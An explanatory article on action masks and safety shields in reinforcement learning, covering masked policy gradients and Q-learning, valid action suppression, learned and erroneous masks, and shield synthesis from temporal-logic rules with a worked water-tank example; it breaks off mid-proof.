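# Action masking and safety shields in reinforcement learning

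## What action masks and safety shields are

Action masking and safety shielding place hard limits on a reinforcement learning agent, a program that learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. Under both, the agent chooses freely at every step from a set of permitted actions, and nothing it learns lets it choose any other. Game-playing programs use masks to rule out illegal moves. Shields come from formal methods, a part of computer science which uses mathematical proof to check whether a system obeys a written rule. Researchers develop them for agents that could do damage, such as drones and self-driving cars.

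### Learning by trial and error

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the setting with a delivery drone moving over a grid of cells, some of which contain buildings. The cell the drone occupies is the *state*. In each state the drone picks one of four *actions*: north, east, south or west. A southwest wind makes the outcome uncertain, so a drone heading north from cell 4A arrives in 4B with probability p and hits the building in 5B with probability 1 − p. After each step the drone receives a number called the *reward*. In the paper's demonstrations, the reward is positive for a delivery, negative for a collision and slightly negative for every step, so detours lower the total.

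States, actions, transition probabilities and rewards make up a *Markov decision process* (MDP), the standard model in reinforcement learning. A *policy* is a rule that gives the agent an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. Learning means adjusting the policy to raise the expected *return*, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the first reward and r₁ the next. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

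At the start, the agent knows neither the probabilities nor the rewards. It has to explore by trying actions to see what happens, and exploit by using the actions that have earned the most reward so far. A drone that has never flown east from a given cell can only find out that a building stands there by crashing into it.

The crashes continue even after the drone has learned. Under a common exploration rule, ε-greedy, the agent takes a random action with a small probability ε and its best-known action otherwise. With ε = 0.1 and four actions, a drone next to a wall still flies into it on 2.5 percent of its steps. Over 40 such steps, the chance of at least one crash is about 64 percent. This matters far more on a real drone than in a simulator.

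### Permitted set, mask and shield

The *permitted set* contains the actions that the agent may execute in its current state. An *action mask* records that set as a yes or no for each action, and gives every "no" a probability of zero before the agent chooses. Take a drone that puts 25 percent on each direction while a building stands to the east. The mask sets east to zero and rescales the other three directions to a third each. However long the drone trains, it cannot draw east in that cell. (The learning update has to use the rescaled probabilities too, which takes some care.)

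A *shield* is a component outside the agent that restricts or overrides its actions to enforce a *safety specification*, a formal statement of what must never happen. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a shield as something that assigns a set of allowed actions to each state and must leave the agent's choice unchanged if it is in that set. A pre-shield gives the agent this set before it chooses, while a post-shield checks the chosen action and replaces it if it is not allowed.

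A requirement on an agent's behaviour counts as a safety specification only if any violation shows after finitely many steps. "The drone never collides" qualifies, and so does "the drone arrives within 30 minutes", because any failure is clear once 30 minutes have passed. "The drone arrives eventually" does not qualify, because no finite flight can prove it false.

In practice, a pre-shield and a mask are often the same piece of code. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents software that computes a shield and passes its permitted actions to the learning algorithm as a Boolean mask. The difference is in where the list of permitted actions comes from. A mask for chess takes it directly from the rules of the game, while a shield must compute it from the safety specification and an *environment model*, a simplified description of how the world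 responds to actions.

A shield has to look ahead when calculating which actions are safe. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, give the example of a car heading for a cliff. Forbidding only the last metre is too late, because by then no action can save the car. The shield must remove "keep accelerating" from the allowed actions while braking can still stop the car in time.

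### Why a penalty is weaker

An alternative to blocking bad actions is to subtract reward for them and let the agent learn to avoid them. Könighofer and colleagues list this as one of three families of safe reinforcement learning, along with adding a separate cost function and blocking unsafe actions. A penalty discourages an action, but the agent can still take it.

An agent trained with a penalty may still learn to take an unsafe action if the expected gain exceeds the expected penalty. Suppose flying through a gap between two buildings saves a drone steps worth 1 point, but carries a 5 percent risk of a crash, which is penalized by 10 points. The expected loss is 0.5 points, so the policy with the highest return flies through the gap. Something similar happened in one of the demonstrations by Könighofer and colleagues, where the unshielded drone settled on the shortest and narrowest route,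 which carried a relatively high risk of hitting a building.

Raising the penalty changes the sum but can impair learning. Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, measured this in a small real-time strategy game where the agent had to harvest resources. Most of the commands it could issue were invalid, for instance because they addressed an empty square. One group of agents lost 0, 0.01, 0.1 or 1 point for each invalid command. Another group trained with a mask that let them select and target only valid units.

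On the smallest map, 4 by 4 squares, a penalty of 0.01 worked as well as the mask. Both agents reached a return of 40, which counted as solving the task. With a penalty of 1, the agent learned to avoid invalid commands entirely, but it didn't do the task and earned nothing. On the three larger maps, up to 24 by 24, no penalised agent averaged a return above 1, while the masked agents reached 40 every time. This was mostly because useful choices were much rarer on larger maps. About 2 in 16 squares on the smallest map held a unit that the agent could usefully select, against 2 in 576 on the largest, so a penalised agent spent its training making invalid choices and seldom found a reward.

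This result comes from one simple game task with four training runs per setting, and invalid commands in a game do no harm. But it agrees with what Alshiekh and colleagues saw in a 9 by 9 grid world with walls and bombs, where an unshielded agent with large penalties earned less reward than a shielded agent. An unshielded agent without the large penalties did reach the shielded agent's reward, which suggests that the size of the penalties caused the shortfall.

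*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) points out that penalties have the advantage of needing no explicit model of the environment, since the agent learns about danger from experience. A mask or a shield requires someone to know beforehand which actions are dangerous. A penalty may well be the sensible choice when a failure does little harm and a model is hard to build. But it offers no guarantee of safety during or after training, which matters when even one failure is unacceptable.

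### Two ways of making the list

Masks and shields both restrict the agent to a whitelist of actions. Designers can build the whitelist by starting with every action and removing those that could lead to a violation, or by starting with an empty list and adding an action only after proving that it is safe.

A minimally interfering shield, as Alshiekh and colleagues define it, blocks an action only if that action could endanger safety. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) describes the same property as never blocking any action of an agent that already satisfies the specification. The amount of safe behaviour a shield allows is called its *permissiveness*, and a shield that blocks only what it must is maximally permissive.

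Krasowski and colleagues describe the second route. Their safety function φ(s, a) equals 1 if a verification procedure has confirmed that action a is safe in state s, and 0 otherwise, including when the procedure was inconclusive. To check an action, the procedure typically computes a set that includes every state the action could lead to, and possibly others. It then confirms that all of these states are safe and that each has a further verified action. Because the set is deliberately overestimated, the procedure never passes an unsafe action, but it may reject safe ones. If the wind can push the drone by at most one cell and the procedure allows for two, the drone loses some safe routes.

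In a small, finite model, the two approaches produce the same list. Alshiekh and colleagues can calculate exactly which actions allow the agent to stay safe whatever the modelled environment does, so every action that cannot lead to a violation is also proved safe. The lists can differ when the model is too large, or its states too finely graded, for an exact answer. Some actions then remain undecided, and someone has to choose whether to allow them. The verification-based list excludes them.

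Even the exact shield is more cautious than the term "minimal interference" may suggest. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that every action their shield blocks would risk a violation in *some* environment that fits the model, but the agent's actual environment may be milder. A coarse model therefore produces a strict shield, and a designer who wants a more permissive one has to model the environment more precisely.

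### Where the methods come from

Game-playing programs first used masks as a programming detail. In *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go*, Clark and Storkey (2014) trained a network to predict expert players' moves by imitation, without a reward. They set the probability of illegal moves to zero and rescaled the rest, and they also tried leaving illegal moves out during training. The network had learned to avoid illegal moves almost perfectly without masking, but they masked during training anyway because they guessed it would give the network a simpler function to learn.

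Reinforcement learning for board games and video games has used the same device. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), which introduced the program AlphaZero, encodes 4,672 possible chess moves and masks out the illegal ones in each position. *StarCraft II* (2017) masks out commands that are currently unavailable in the game. The video game Dota 2 has 1,837,080 possible actions, according to Huang and Ontañón, and it is hard to see how an agent could learn to play it without a mask. Yet they found that earlier papers described masking in a few sentences at most, and that nobody had worked out why it is compatible with the learning algorithms it is used with.

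Shields have a different origin. Könighofer and colleagues relate them to supervisory control theory, which dates from the 1980s and studies how a high-level controller can disable some actions of the controllers below it. The name comes from *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015), which proposed shields for hardware. Some circuit designs are too complex to prove correct, so the paper suggested attaching a small component that watches the output and corrects it when it breaks one of a few critical rules.

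Bloem and colleagues give the example of a traffic light where a highway meets a farm road. The two roads must never have green at once, both must have red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and both must be red for a moment before green switches from one road to the other. A shield that kept both lights red forever would satisfy all of these rules but be useless. Bloem and colleagues therefore require a shield to be correct and to change the output only when it has to, and as little as possible, so that it preserves whatever else the design does well.

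In 2017 Alshiekh and colleagues replaced the circuit with a learning agent. The idea carried over easily because this type of shield depends on the rules and the environment model, and hardly at all on what it guards, so it works for an untrained agent as it does for an unreliable circuit. They tested shielded agents in grid worlds, a driving simulation, the Atari game *Seaquest* and a water tank, and reported that the shielded agents did at least as well as unshielded ones in every case.

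Shields, unlike masks, have not since become routine. Pranger and Könighofer attribute this to the software for computing shields, which ran from the command line while most reinforcement learning happens in Python, and which required users to write the environment model in a specialist language that few of them know. Their 2026 library removes the first obstacle, but users must still supply the model, except in the practice environments for which they generate it automatically.

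### Effectiveness, cost and exploitation

In a demonstration by Könighofer and colleagues, a drone had to deliver packages while avoiding a second drone, which the shield's model treated as actively trying to collide. The shielded agent never violated the safety rule and learned the task in a fraction of the time that the unshielded agent needed. This strong result comes from a grid world that could be modeled completely. A shield guarantees safety only relative to its model, so if the model marks a dangerous state as harmless, the shield will let the agent enter it.

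A shield can speed up learning by keeping the agent out of useless regions. It can also slow learning, because the agent sometimes learns something about its task from unsafe states. A strict shield may also rule out the best policy. In addition, someone has to write the specification and the model.

A *specification gap* is a harm that the rule, the environment model or the sensors behind a shield fail to represent. A shield can keep the drone out of every state marked "collision", but it cannot ensure that the camera recognises an obstacle. A rule against collisions also does not forbid flying two metres above a school playground. If that is the shortest way to the customer, and the reward counts only deliveries, crashes and steps, an agent that learns well will fly there.

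## Masking forbidden actions inside a learning algorithm

Most current agents choose their actions with a neural network whose last layer gives every action a score. The softmax function turns the scores l₁, …, lₙ into probabilities: π(aᵢ) = exp(lᵢ) / (exp(l₁) + … + exp(lₙ)). The network has a fixed number of outputs, so it cannot drop an action in the states where that action is forbidden. A mask changes the scores instead. (Continuous actions, such as a steering angle, have no such list of scores and need a different kind of mask.)

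### The masked softmax

The procedure for one decision has four steps:

1. The network computes a score for every action.
2. The program replaces the score of each forbidden action with a large negative number, such as −10⁸.
3. The softmax converts the new scores into probabilities, and the agent draws its action from them.
4. When the program later updates the network, it uses the same masked probabilities.

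Huang and Ontañón give an example with four actions that each score 1.0. Without a mask, each has a probability of 0.25. If the third action is forbidden, the mask replaces its score with −10⁸, and the probabilities become 0.33, 0.33, 0 and 0.33. A computer stores exp(−10⁸) as exactly zero, so the agent can never draw the third action. With a replacement score of −20, the action would have about a one in four billion chance at each step, so an agent that trains for a billion steps could still draw it.

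The update in step 4 is used by policy gradient algorithms, which run the policy, record the return G that followed each action, and adjust the network to make actions with high returns more probable. For an action a drawn in state s, the adjustment is proportional to G · ∇ log π(a|s). With a softmax, the derivative of log π(a|s) is 1 − π(a|s) with respect to the score of a, and −π(b|s) with respect to the score of any other action b.

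Suppose the agent draws the first action and earns a reward of 1. The unmasked gradient is [0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25], so the first score rises and the other three fall. The masked gradient is [0.67, −0.33, 0, −0.33], so the score of the third action, which is forbidden, does not change. The agent learns nothing about that action from a state where it cannot take it.

The policy gradient theorem requires a policy that depends smoothly on the network's parameters. Huang and Ontañón show that a masked policy meets this requirement by treating the mask as part of the policy rather than as outside interference. In any state, the mask either leaves a score alone or replaces it with a constant. Both operations are differentiable, so the masked probabilities are too, and the theorem applies. The update is then the true gradient of the expected return of the masked policy, which is the policy that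 chooses the actions. The proof doesn't require the mask to be correct.

### Masking the draw but not the update

A programmer can easily apply the mask in step 3 and forget it in step 4. The mistake is hard to notice because the agent still never takes a forbidden action, but the update follows the gradient of a different policy from the one that chose the action.

In the four-action example, every permitted action earns 1, so there is nothing to improve and the average update should be zero. It is zero when the mask is applied in both steps. When the mask is applied only in the draw, the average update lowers the forbidden action's score by 0.25 and raises each of the others by 0.083. Many algorithms first subtract an estimate of the average return from G, which removes this drift if the estimate is accurate.

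Huang and Ontañón used such an algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), with the half-applied mask, and its updates were still unstable. Their agents earned good returns, and on the smallest map they even learned to cross to the other side and harvest extra resources. But the policy changed far more from one update to the next than it did with the full mask. On the largest map, the agents needed 49 percent of the training time to reach the target return, compared with 18 percent with the full mask. Huang and Ontañón suspect that such unstable updates would do more damage in a harder task.

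### Masked Q-learning

A similar mistake can occur in Q-learning, the other main family of methods. The agent estimates Q(s, a), the return it can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards. After each step to a new state s′ with reward r, it moves Q(s, a) a little towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), where the maximum is over the next actions a′. If the designer masks only the agent's choices, that maximum still includes forbidden actions, so the agent can value a state for actions it will never be allowed to take.

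*Deep Constrained Q-learning* (Kalweit, Huegle and colleagues, 2020) uses a fork in a road to show the effect of masking only the agent's choice of action. The upper branch leads to a reward of 3 through an unsafe state, and also to a safe reward of 1. The lower branch leads safely to a reward of 2. An ordinary Q-learner takes the upper branch and collects 3. An agent that masks only its choices also takes the upper branch, because it still estimates a reward of 3 there, but the mask blocks the unsafe state and the agent gets 1. Taking the maximum over only the permitted next actions in the Q-learning update fixes this. The upper branch is then worth 1, so the agent takes the lower branch and earns 2.

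The change is equally small in a deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates Q with a neural network. For each stored transition, the program determines which actions are permitted in the *next* state and restricts the maximum to them. Kalweit and colleagues tested this on simulated motorway driving, where an agent could keep its lane or change left or right, and earned reward for staying close to a desired speed. Three rules applied: no unsafe lane changes, keep right when there is room, and no more than two lane changes in ten seconds. Over ten training runs, the agent with the restricted maximum drove fast and broke no rule, while the agent with a mask only on its choice of actions never changed lanes. However, the agent applied the third rule using a learned prediction of its own future lane changes, so that rule was less of a hard limit than the other two.

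Kalweit and colleagues proved that a related method, constrained policy iteration, converges to the best deterministic policy that obeys the constraints. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) later gave convergence guarantees in *RECREG* for a safety-aware update of this type, in problems small enough to store one value for every state-action pair.

### How much masks helped in games

In their 2020 harvesting experiment, Huang and Ontañón also tested mask-trained agents with the mask removed. The table gives the average returns, and a return of 40 again counts as solving the task.

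| Map | Full mask | Best penalty | Mask on the draw only | Mask removed after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 59.6 | 33.5 |
| 10 × 10 | 40.0 | 0.5 | 40.0 | 25.9 |
| 16 × 16 | 40.0 | 1.0 | 40.0 | 17.3 |
| 24 × 24 | 40.0 | 0.5 | 38.5 | 17.4 |

The masked agents found their first reward after 250 to 400 of the 500,000 training steps, or about two games. On the 10 by 10 map, the penalised agents needed roughly 8,000 to 17,000 steps. Map size still made some difference to the masked agents, which took 9 percent of the training time to solve the smallest map and 18 percent to solve the largest.

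The mask covered only two of the eight parts of a command in this game, which unit acts and which unit it attacks. The agent could still tell a worker to harvest in a direction with nothing to harvest. A mask can evidently help a great deal without ruling out every useless action, provided it removes most of them.

Removing the mask after training reduced returns, especially on the larger maps. On the two largest, the agents selected invalid squares in about 150 to 165 steps of a game that lasted at most 200, but still did much better than the penalised agents.

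Masks don't help in every task. Kanervisto, Scheller and Hautamäki (2020), in *Action Space Shaping in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compared agents with and without masks on four small tasks in StarCraft II. The mask was crucial for building up production of soldiers and clearly helped with running an economy, but it made no difference in a navigation task and a small battle.

### Valid action suppression

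Unmasked agents struggle partly because they waste attempts on invalid actions. In *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026) identify another reason, which is that an unmasked agent can unlearn a useful action before it reaches a state where the action works.

Suppose an agent is in a corridor with a staircase at the far end. The action "descend" does nothing in the corridor, so it earns less than walking on, and each update lowers its score there. But the network uses the same parameters for the corridor and the staircase, so these updates also lower the score of "descend" at the staircase, where the agent has never stood.

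Zabounidis and colleagues prove a bound on this effect for an action a and an unvisited state s\* in which a is valid. The bound needs two conditions to hold until the agent first reaches s\*:

- Action a is invalid in every state the agent has visited, and is worse there than the best valid action by some positive margin.
- The network represents s\* similarly enough to the visited states. Write φ(s) for the list of activations from which the network computes its scores, and c(s) = π(a|s)·|A(s, a)|, where the advantage A(s, a) is the difference between the return of a and the policy's average return in s. The condition is that φ(s\*) · E[c(s)φ(s)] > 0, where the average E runs over visited states.

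Each update then lowers the score of a at s\* by κ = η φ(s\*) · E[c(s)φ(s)], where η is the learning rate. If all n actions start equally probable and these reductions sum to K, the probability of a at s\* is at most exp(−K)/n.

After the updates, the exponentiated score of a has shrunk by a factor of exp(−K). The changes to all n scores in a state add up to zero, so the sum in the softmax's denominator cannot fall below its starting value, because the exponential function is convex. Dividing the exponentiated score by this sum proves the bound.

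In a game with 43 actions, each action starts with a probability of 1/43, or 2.3 percent. The upper bound on that probability falls to 0.3 percent at K = 2, 0.016 percent at K = 5 and about one in a million at K = 10. At K = 5, an agent on the staircase would descend less than once in 6,000 steps.

The decay is exponential in K, but not necessarily in the number of updates. Each reduction κ is proportional to the action's probability in the visited states, so K grows more slowly as the agent tries "descend" less often in the corridor.

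Designers often add an entropy bonus, a reward for keeping the policy random, which should counteract suppression. Zabounidis and colleagues show that a bonus of weight β keeps an action's probability above exp(−r/(β(1 − γ))) in the long run, where r is the largest possible reward. This lower bound is far too weak to matter. In one of their configurations, β was 0.01 and γ was 0.99, so the bound is exp(−10,000) even if the largest reward is only 1. The bonus may be more effective in practice than the bound guarantees, but a larger bonus also makes the agent act more randomly everywhere.

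They then measured suppression in Craftax, a survival game with 43 actions and nine floors, where invalid actions have no effect and carry no penalty. Without a mask, the probability of "descend" on a usable staircase fell from 2.3 percent to below 0.01 percent within 50 million steps and stayed below 1 percent for more than 100 million steps. With a mask, it remained above roughly 50 percent. In a simpler game with 11 actions, the probability of opening a door fell from 9 percent to below 0.1 percent.

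These measurements fit the theory well, though the theorem assumes fixed activations φ, and a deep network changes them as it learns. The long-run damage was modest. After a billion steps, the strongest type of unmasked agent scored 43.9 in Craftax, against 45.6 for its masked counterpart. In a reduced version of the game, the unmasked agent scored slightly higher, at 19.2 against 18.9. Suppression mainly delays learning if the agent eventually finds enough staircases by chance, but an agent trained for fewer steps may never find enough.

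### Running without the mask

Masked training never updates the score of a forbidden action in the states where it is forbidden, so the network isn't trained to recognize when the action is forbidden. This is a problem if the mask is available only during training, for example because a simulator supplies it and the real robot has no equivalent.

Zabounidis and colleagues tested this on three types of network. They also tried to remedy it by training the network to predict the mask. For each action, an extra output estimates whether the action is valid in the current state, and training corrects this estimate against the true mask. Errors count for more if they would change the agent's behaviour. After training, the predicted mask can replace the true one.

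| Craftax score | Simple feedforward network | Recurrent network | Transformer hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without a mask | 26.9 | 36.7 | 43.9 |
| Trained with a mask, tested with it | 30.4 | 38.3 | 45.6 |
| Trained with a mask, tested without it | −0.9 | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| Trained with mask and predictor, tested with true mask | 28.7 | 38.1 | 48.8 |
| Trained with mask and predictor, tested with predicted mask | 28.6 | 36.4 | 43.2 |

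Without the mask, the ordinary masked agents scored −0.9, which is the score for achieving nothing and losing nine points of health. They did much worse than Huang and Ontañón's harvesting agents, which kept between two fifths and four fifths of their return. The difference may come from the games. The harvesting agents usually commanded the same two units, while the valid actions in Craftax change constantly with the agent's surroundings and possessions.

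The predictor prevented the collapse. With the predicted mask, the agent scored 43.2, about 11 percent below the 48.8 it scored with the true mask. Its score was close to the 43.9 of an agent trained without any mask, although it avoided the long period of suppression during training. Zabounidis and colleagues report a drop of 2 percent because they compare 43.2 with 43.9.

A predicted mask also cannot guarantee that forbidden actions are blocked. The predictor was right 99 percent of the time. If that figure is an average over all 43 actions, a mask contains 0.43 errors on average, or nearly one error every two steps. Most of these errors do little harm in a game, where an invalid action does nothing. If the forbidden actions were dangerous, the same error rate would be unacceptable.

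### Learning the mask by trial

The predictor needs a true mask to learn from, but sometimes none is available and the agent can only find out what is forbidden by trying. Seurin, Preux and Pietquin (2019), in *I'm Sorry Dave, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, considered industrial robots and power grids, where a controller rejects forbidden commands. They added a term to the DQN's training objective that lets it learn from these rejections. The agent attempted forbidden actions less often during training and learned faster than a standard DQN.

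Reboul, Croissant and Halconruy (2026), in *Confessions of a Masked MDP*, ask how many mistakes such an agent has to make. One example is building design, where each action refines the current plan and checking the result against the constraints may require a long simulation. They criticise using penalties to learn the mask, because a penalty mixes information that is certain with a noisy reward. A single attempt shows whether an action is allowed in a state, so an agent has no reason to repeat a known violation.

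In this model, the validity of an action depends on a formula with d unknown numbers, and each attempt reveals the exact value of the formula for that action. An agent that never takes an action it knows is invalid makes at most d mistakes. Some mistakes are unavoidable, however, and each one ends all further reward in that episode. If an episode lasts H steps with a reward of at most 1 per step, any algorithm loses at least (H/4) · min(T, d − 1) in expected reward over T episodes in the worst case. With H = 100, d = 11 and at least ten episodes, this lower bound is 250.

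An agent can reduce the loss in less extreme cases by choosing where to experiment. Reboul and colleagues describe a problem in which the agent can test an uncertain action either at the start of an episode, where a mistake loses everything, or at the end, where it loses one point. An agent that always pursues the best outcome it still considers possible never tests the action at the end, so they propose an algorithm that plans its experiments. This works when mistakes only reduce reward, but it helps little when the first mistake is a crash.

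### Wrong masks

A hand-written mask can wrongly permit a useless action or wrongly forbid a good one. The agent learns to avoid a useless action after some wasted attempts, but it never discovers a good action that the mask forbids. The forbidden action has zero probability and zero gradient, so training produces no evidence that the mask is wrong, however long it continues. For a mask that protects against harm, wrongly permitting an action is the more serious error.

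The convergence proofs don't guarantee a good policy when the mask removes actions that an optimal policy would take. *Learn What Not to Learn* (2018) proves that Q-learning still converges when a program eliminates actions during learning, but assumes that the program eliminates only actions no optimal policy would take. The results for masked Q-learning guarantee only the best policy among those the mask allows, which may be a poor one.

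The code for a hand-written mask can easily differ from its description in small ways. Zabounidis and colleagues wrote their masks by hand to match the rules of each game, such as a requirement to kill eight monsters before using a staircase. For the door-opening game, they describe the agent as always able to kick, but the mask's code allows kicking only next to a locked door. This difference is harmless because locked doors are the only reason to kick. A similar error involving "open door" would have made the task impossible.

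The risk grows when designers use masks to enforce advice as well as rules. Stappert, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research*, tried this on three business problems. In one, a car paint shop, the agent had to reorder cars to minimise colour changes. Masks that enforced sensible moves roughly halved colour changes in the largest setup.

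In another task, the agent had to keep a company's electricity use below a limit. It could switch off the air conditioning for 15 minutes at a time, but only three times a day. Without a mask, it never solved the task. This is unsurprising, since an untrained agent choosing at random uses up its three chances within about an hour and a half. Stappert and colleagues then added a mask that let the agent switch off the air conditioning only when the forecast for the next period exceeded a threshold. With perfect forecasts, a low threshold didn't help, but a high one let the agent succeed every time.

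With unreliable forecasts, the same mask sometimes forbade the right action. The strictest threshold was 1.2, and the noisiest forecasts had a standard deviation of 0.4. With these settings, if the true load is going to be 1.3, which is over the limit of 1.24, the forecast falls below the threshold about 40 percent of the time, and the mask then forbids the agent from switching off. The agent solved 34 percent of cases with these settings. That was still the best result of any mask at this noise level, so a mask with known errors can be better than none.

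In the third problem, by contrast, masking sometimes raised costs. The agent had to order stock for a warehouse, and the masks kept its orders near or above the quantity that a standard rule of thumb recommends. This rule works best when running out of stock is expensive. When a lost sale cost four times as much as storing an item, both masks reduced total costs. When the two cost the same and delivery times varied, the unmasked agent's average cost was 3.27, while the masked agents' were 3.56 and 3.79, because the masks ruled out smaller orders that would have cost less.

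Stappert and colleagues could see this only because they had also trained an agent without a mask. Kanervisto and colleagues recommend a similar check for games, in which the designer begins with the few actions the task requires and adds others back once the agent has learned something. In the shooter Doom, their agents did better in the harder scenarios with more buttons, including ones that designers often remove. Adding actions back does little harm in a game, but if the mask exists to prevent damage, the designer has to run the comparison in a simulator and trust that it resembles the real system.

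## Turning a written safety rule into a shield

Someone who writes a mask by hand has to work out which actions are safe in every state. In shield synthesis, an algorithm computes the set of permitted actions for each state from the safety specification and the environment model. Alshiekh and colleagues explain the procedure with a hot water tank example that is simple enough to check by hand.

The tank holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. Between 0 and 1 litre flows out per second. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in per second while the inlet valve is open, and none while it is closed. The valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds, because frequent switching wears it out. An agent controls the valve and tries to save heating energy. The heater's consumption depends on the water level in a way the designer doesn't know, so the agent has to learn it, but the shield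 needs no information about energy.

### Writing the rule in logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for rules about sequences of events. A formula starts from simple statements about one time step, such as "the valve is open", and combines them with "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "not" (¬), "implies" (→) and four temporal operators:

- X p means that p holds at the next step.
- G p means that p holds now and at every later step.
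- F p means that p holds now or at some later step.
- p U q means that q holds at some point and p holds at every step before it.

With one step per second, the rule for the tank is:

```
G(level > 0) ∧ G(level < 100)
∧ G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close))
∧ G((close ∧ X open) → (XX open ∧ XXX open))
```

The second line applies whenever the valve is open at one step and closed at the next. The valve must then stay closed for two more steps, for three seconds in total. The third line does the same for opening.

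A single reading of the level is enough to check the first line, but checking the valve requires remembering earlier events. An automaton keeps this memory in its state. It is in one state at a time, and a table gives the next state for every combination of current state and new event. A *safety automaton* has a set of safe states and leaves that set as soon as a sequence of events breaks the rule. Known algorithms translate any LTL safety rule into a safety automaton.

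For the valve, the automaton has to track the current setting and whether the valve has held it for one second, two, or at least three, which gives six safe states. If the valve has been closed for one second, the action "open" leads to an error state. If it has been closed for at least three, the same action leads to the state "open for one second". A level below 1 litre or above 99 leads to the error state at any time.

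### Adding a model of the tank

The automaton can detect an overflow only once it has happened, so the shield needs an environment model to look ahead. In the model, the level changes in whole litres, rising by 0, 1 or 2 per second while the valve is open and falling by 0 or 1 while it is closed. The model contains no probabilities. It only has to allow everything the real tank can do, and it may also allow things that never happen. A small finite model can therefore cover a system with infinitely many states, or one that the designer understands only roughly.

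Alshiekh and colleagues write the model as a second safety automaton, which leaves its safe states if a change occurs that the model rules out, such as a drop of 5 litres in one second. They then run the two automata side by side, so each combined state records both the valve's history and the water level.

The combination becomes a *safety game* between two players. The environment player picks each new reading, and the system player responds with an action. The system player wins if the game never reaches an error state. Treating the environment as a hostile opponent covers the worst case, so a winning strategy keeps the tank safe under every sequence of readings that the model allows.

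The game for the tank has 602 states, which is consistent with six valve states times 100 one-litre bands, plus two special states. One is the error state, for when a rule is broken. The other, which Alshiekh and colleagues call the paradise state, represents every situation in which the tank has departed from the model. The system player always wins from the paradise state.

### Computing the winning region

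The *winning region* is the set of states from which the system player can avoid the error state forever, whatever the environment player does. Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025) describe the standard way to compute it in *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*. The algorithm starts with the set S₀ of all safe states and shrinks it in rounds:

Sₖ₊₁ = {g in Sₖ : at least one action in g leads only to states in Sₖ}

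It stops when a round removes nothing. In a finite game this must happen eventually, because every earlier round removes at least one state.

A simplified tank game with whole-litre levels from 1 to 99 has 6 × 99 = 594 safe states, and it takes three rounds:

1. The first round removes six states. A valve that has been open for only one or two seconds must stay open for another, and the level could rise by 2, so these states are lost at 98 and 99 litres. A valve that has been closed for only one or two seconds must stay closed, and the level could fall by 1, so these states are lost at 1 litre.
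2. The second round removes three more. If the valve has been open for one second at 96 or 97 litres, the next second could lead to a state that the first round removed. The same is true if it has been closed for one second at 2 litres.
3. The third round removes nothing, so the remaining 585 states are the winning region.

| Valve | Levels in the winning region (litres) |
|---|---|
| Open for one second | 1 to 95 |
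| Open for two seconds | 1 to 97 |
| Open for three seconds or more | 1 to 99 |
| Closed for one second | 3 to 99 |
| Closed for two seconds | 2 to 99 |
| Closed for three seconds or more | 1 to 99 |

The shield permits exactly the actions that keep the game inside this region, whatever the environment player does. If the agent opens the valve, the level could rise by 2 litres in the next second, and it must then be at most 95 litres. So the agent may open the valve only if the level is at most 93 litres.

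Simple arithmetic gives the same limit. Opening the valve commits the agent to three seconds of inflow, which could add 3 × 2 = 6 litres if nothing flows out. From 93 litres the level reaches 99 at most, but from 94 it could reach 100. Closing the valve commits the agent to three seconds without inflow, which could drain 3 × 1 = 3 litres. From 4 litres the level falls to 1 at worst, but from 3 it could reach 0. The agent can then open the valve again, and the level stops falling because at least as much water flows in as out.

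Near the limits, the shield also forces some actions. An open valve must close at 98 litres, and a closed one must open at 1 litre. Between 4 and 93 litres, the agent can choose either setting once three seconds have passed.

All these limits depend on both the rule and the model. If the valve had to keep each setting for ten seconds, the agent could open it only when the level was 79 litres or lower and close it only at 11 litres or higher.

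Some combinations leave no winning region. In a 7-litre tank the level must stay between 1 and 6, but opening the valve could add 6 litres, so the agent could never safely open it. With the valve closed at 1 litre, it couldn't safely wait either. The algorithm removes that state, then the state at 2 litres from which waiting could lead to it, and continues until nothing remains. (An 8-litre tank is just large enough.) The designer therefore learns before any agent runs that no shield exists, but not why. *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields* (2025) addresses this problem for rules about numbers.

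### Why the shield is correct

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that an agent under the shield never breaks the rule and always has at least one permitted action. The argument has five steps:

1. The game starts in the winning region.
2. Every state in the region has at least one action that leads only to states in the region, because the algorithm would otherwise have removed the state. The agent therefore never runs out of permitted actions.
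3. The shield permits only such actions, so the game stays in the region whichever of them the agent picks.
4. Every state in the region either satisfies the rule or is the paradise state.
5. The model allows everything the real tank can do, so the game never reaches the paradise state.

It follows that the tank always satisfies the rule, whatever learning algorithm the agent uses.

Steps 2 to 4 hold by construction, but the designer must ensure that steps 1 and 5 hold. The proof also assumes that the sensor is accurate. If the level sensor read 2 litres too low, the shield would let the agent open the valve at a true level of 95, and the tank could overflow.

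### Why the shield blocks no more than it must

The second proof concerns minimal interference. Suppose the shield blocks the action "open" at 94 litres.

- This means that the environment player could force a violation after that action, using only changes that the model allows. Three seconds with 2 litres of inflow and no outflow would do it.
- The violation would come after finitely many steps, because the rule is a safety specification.
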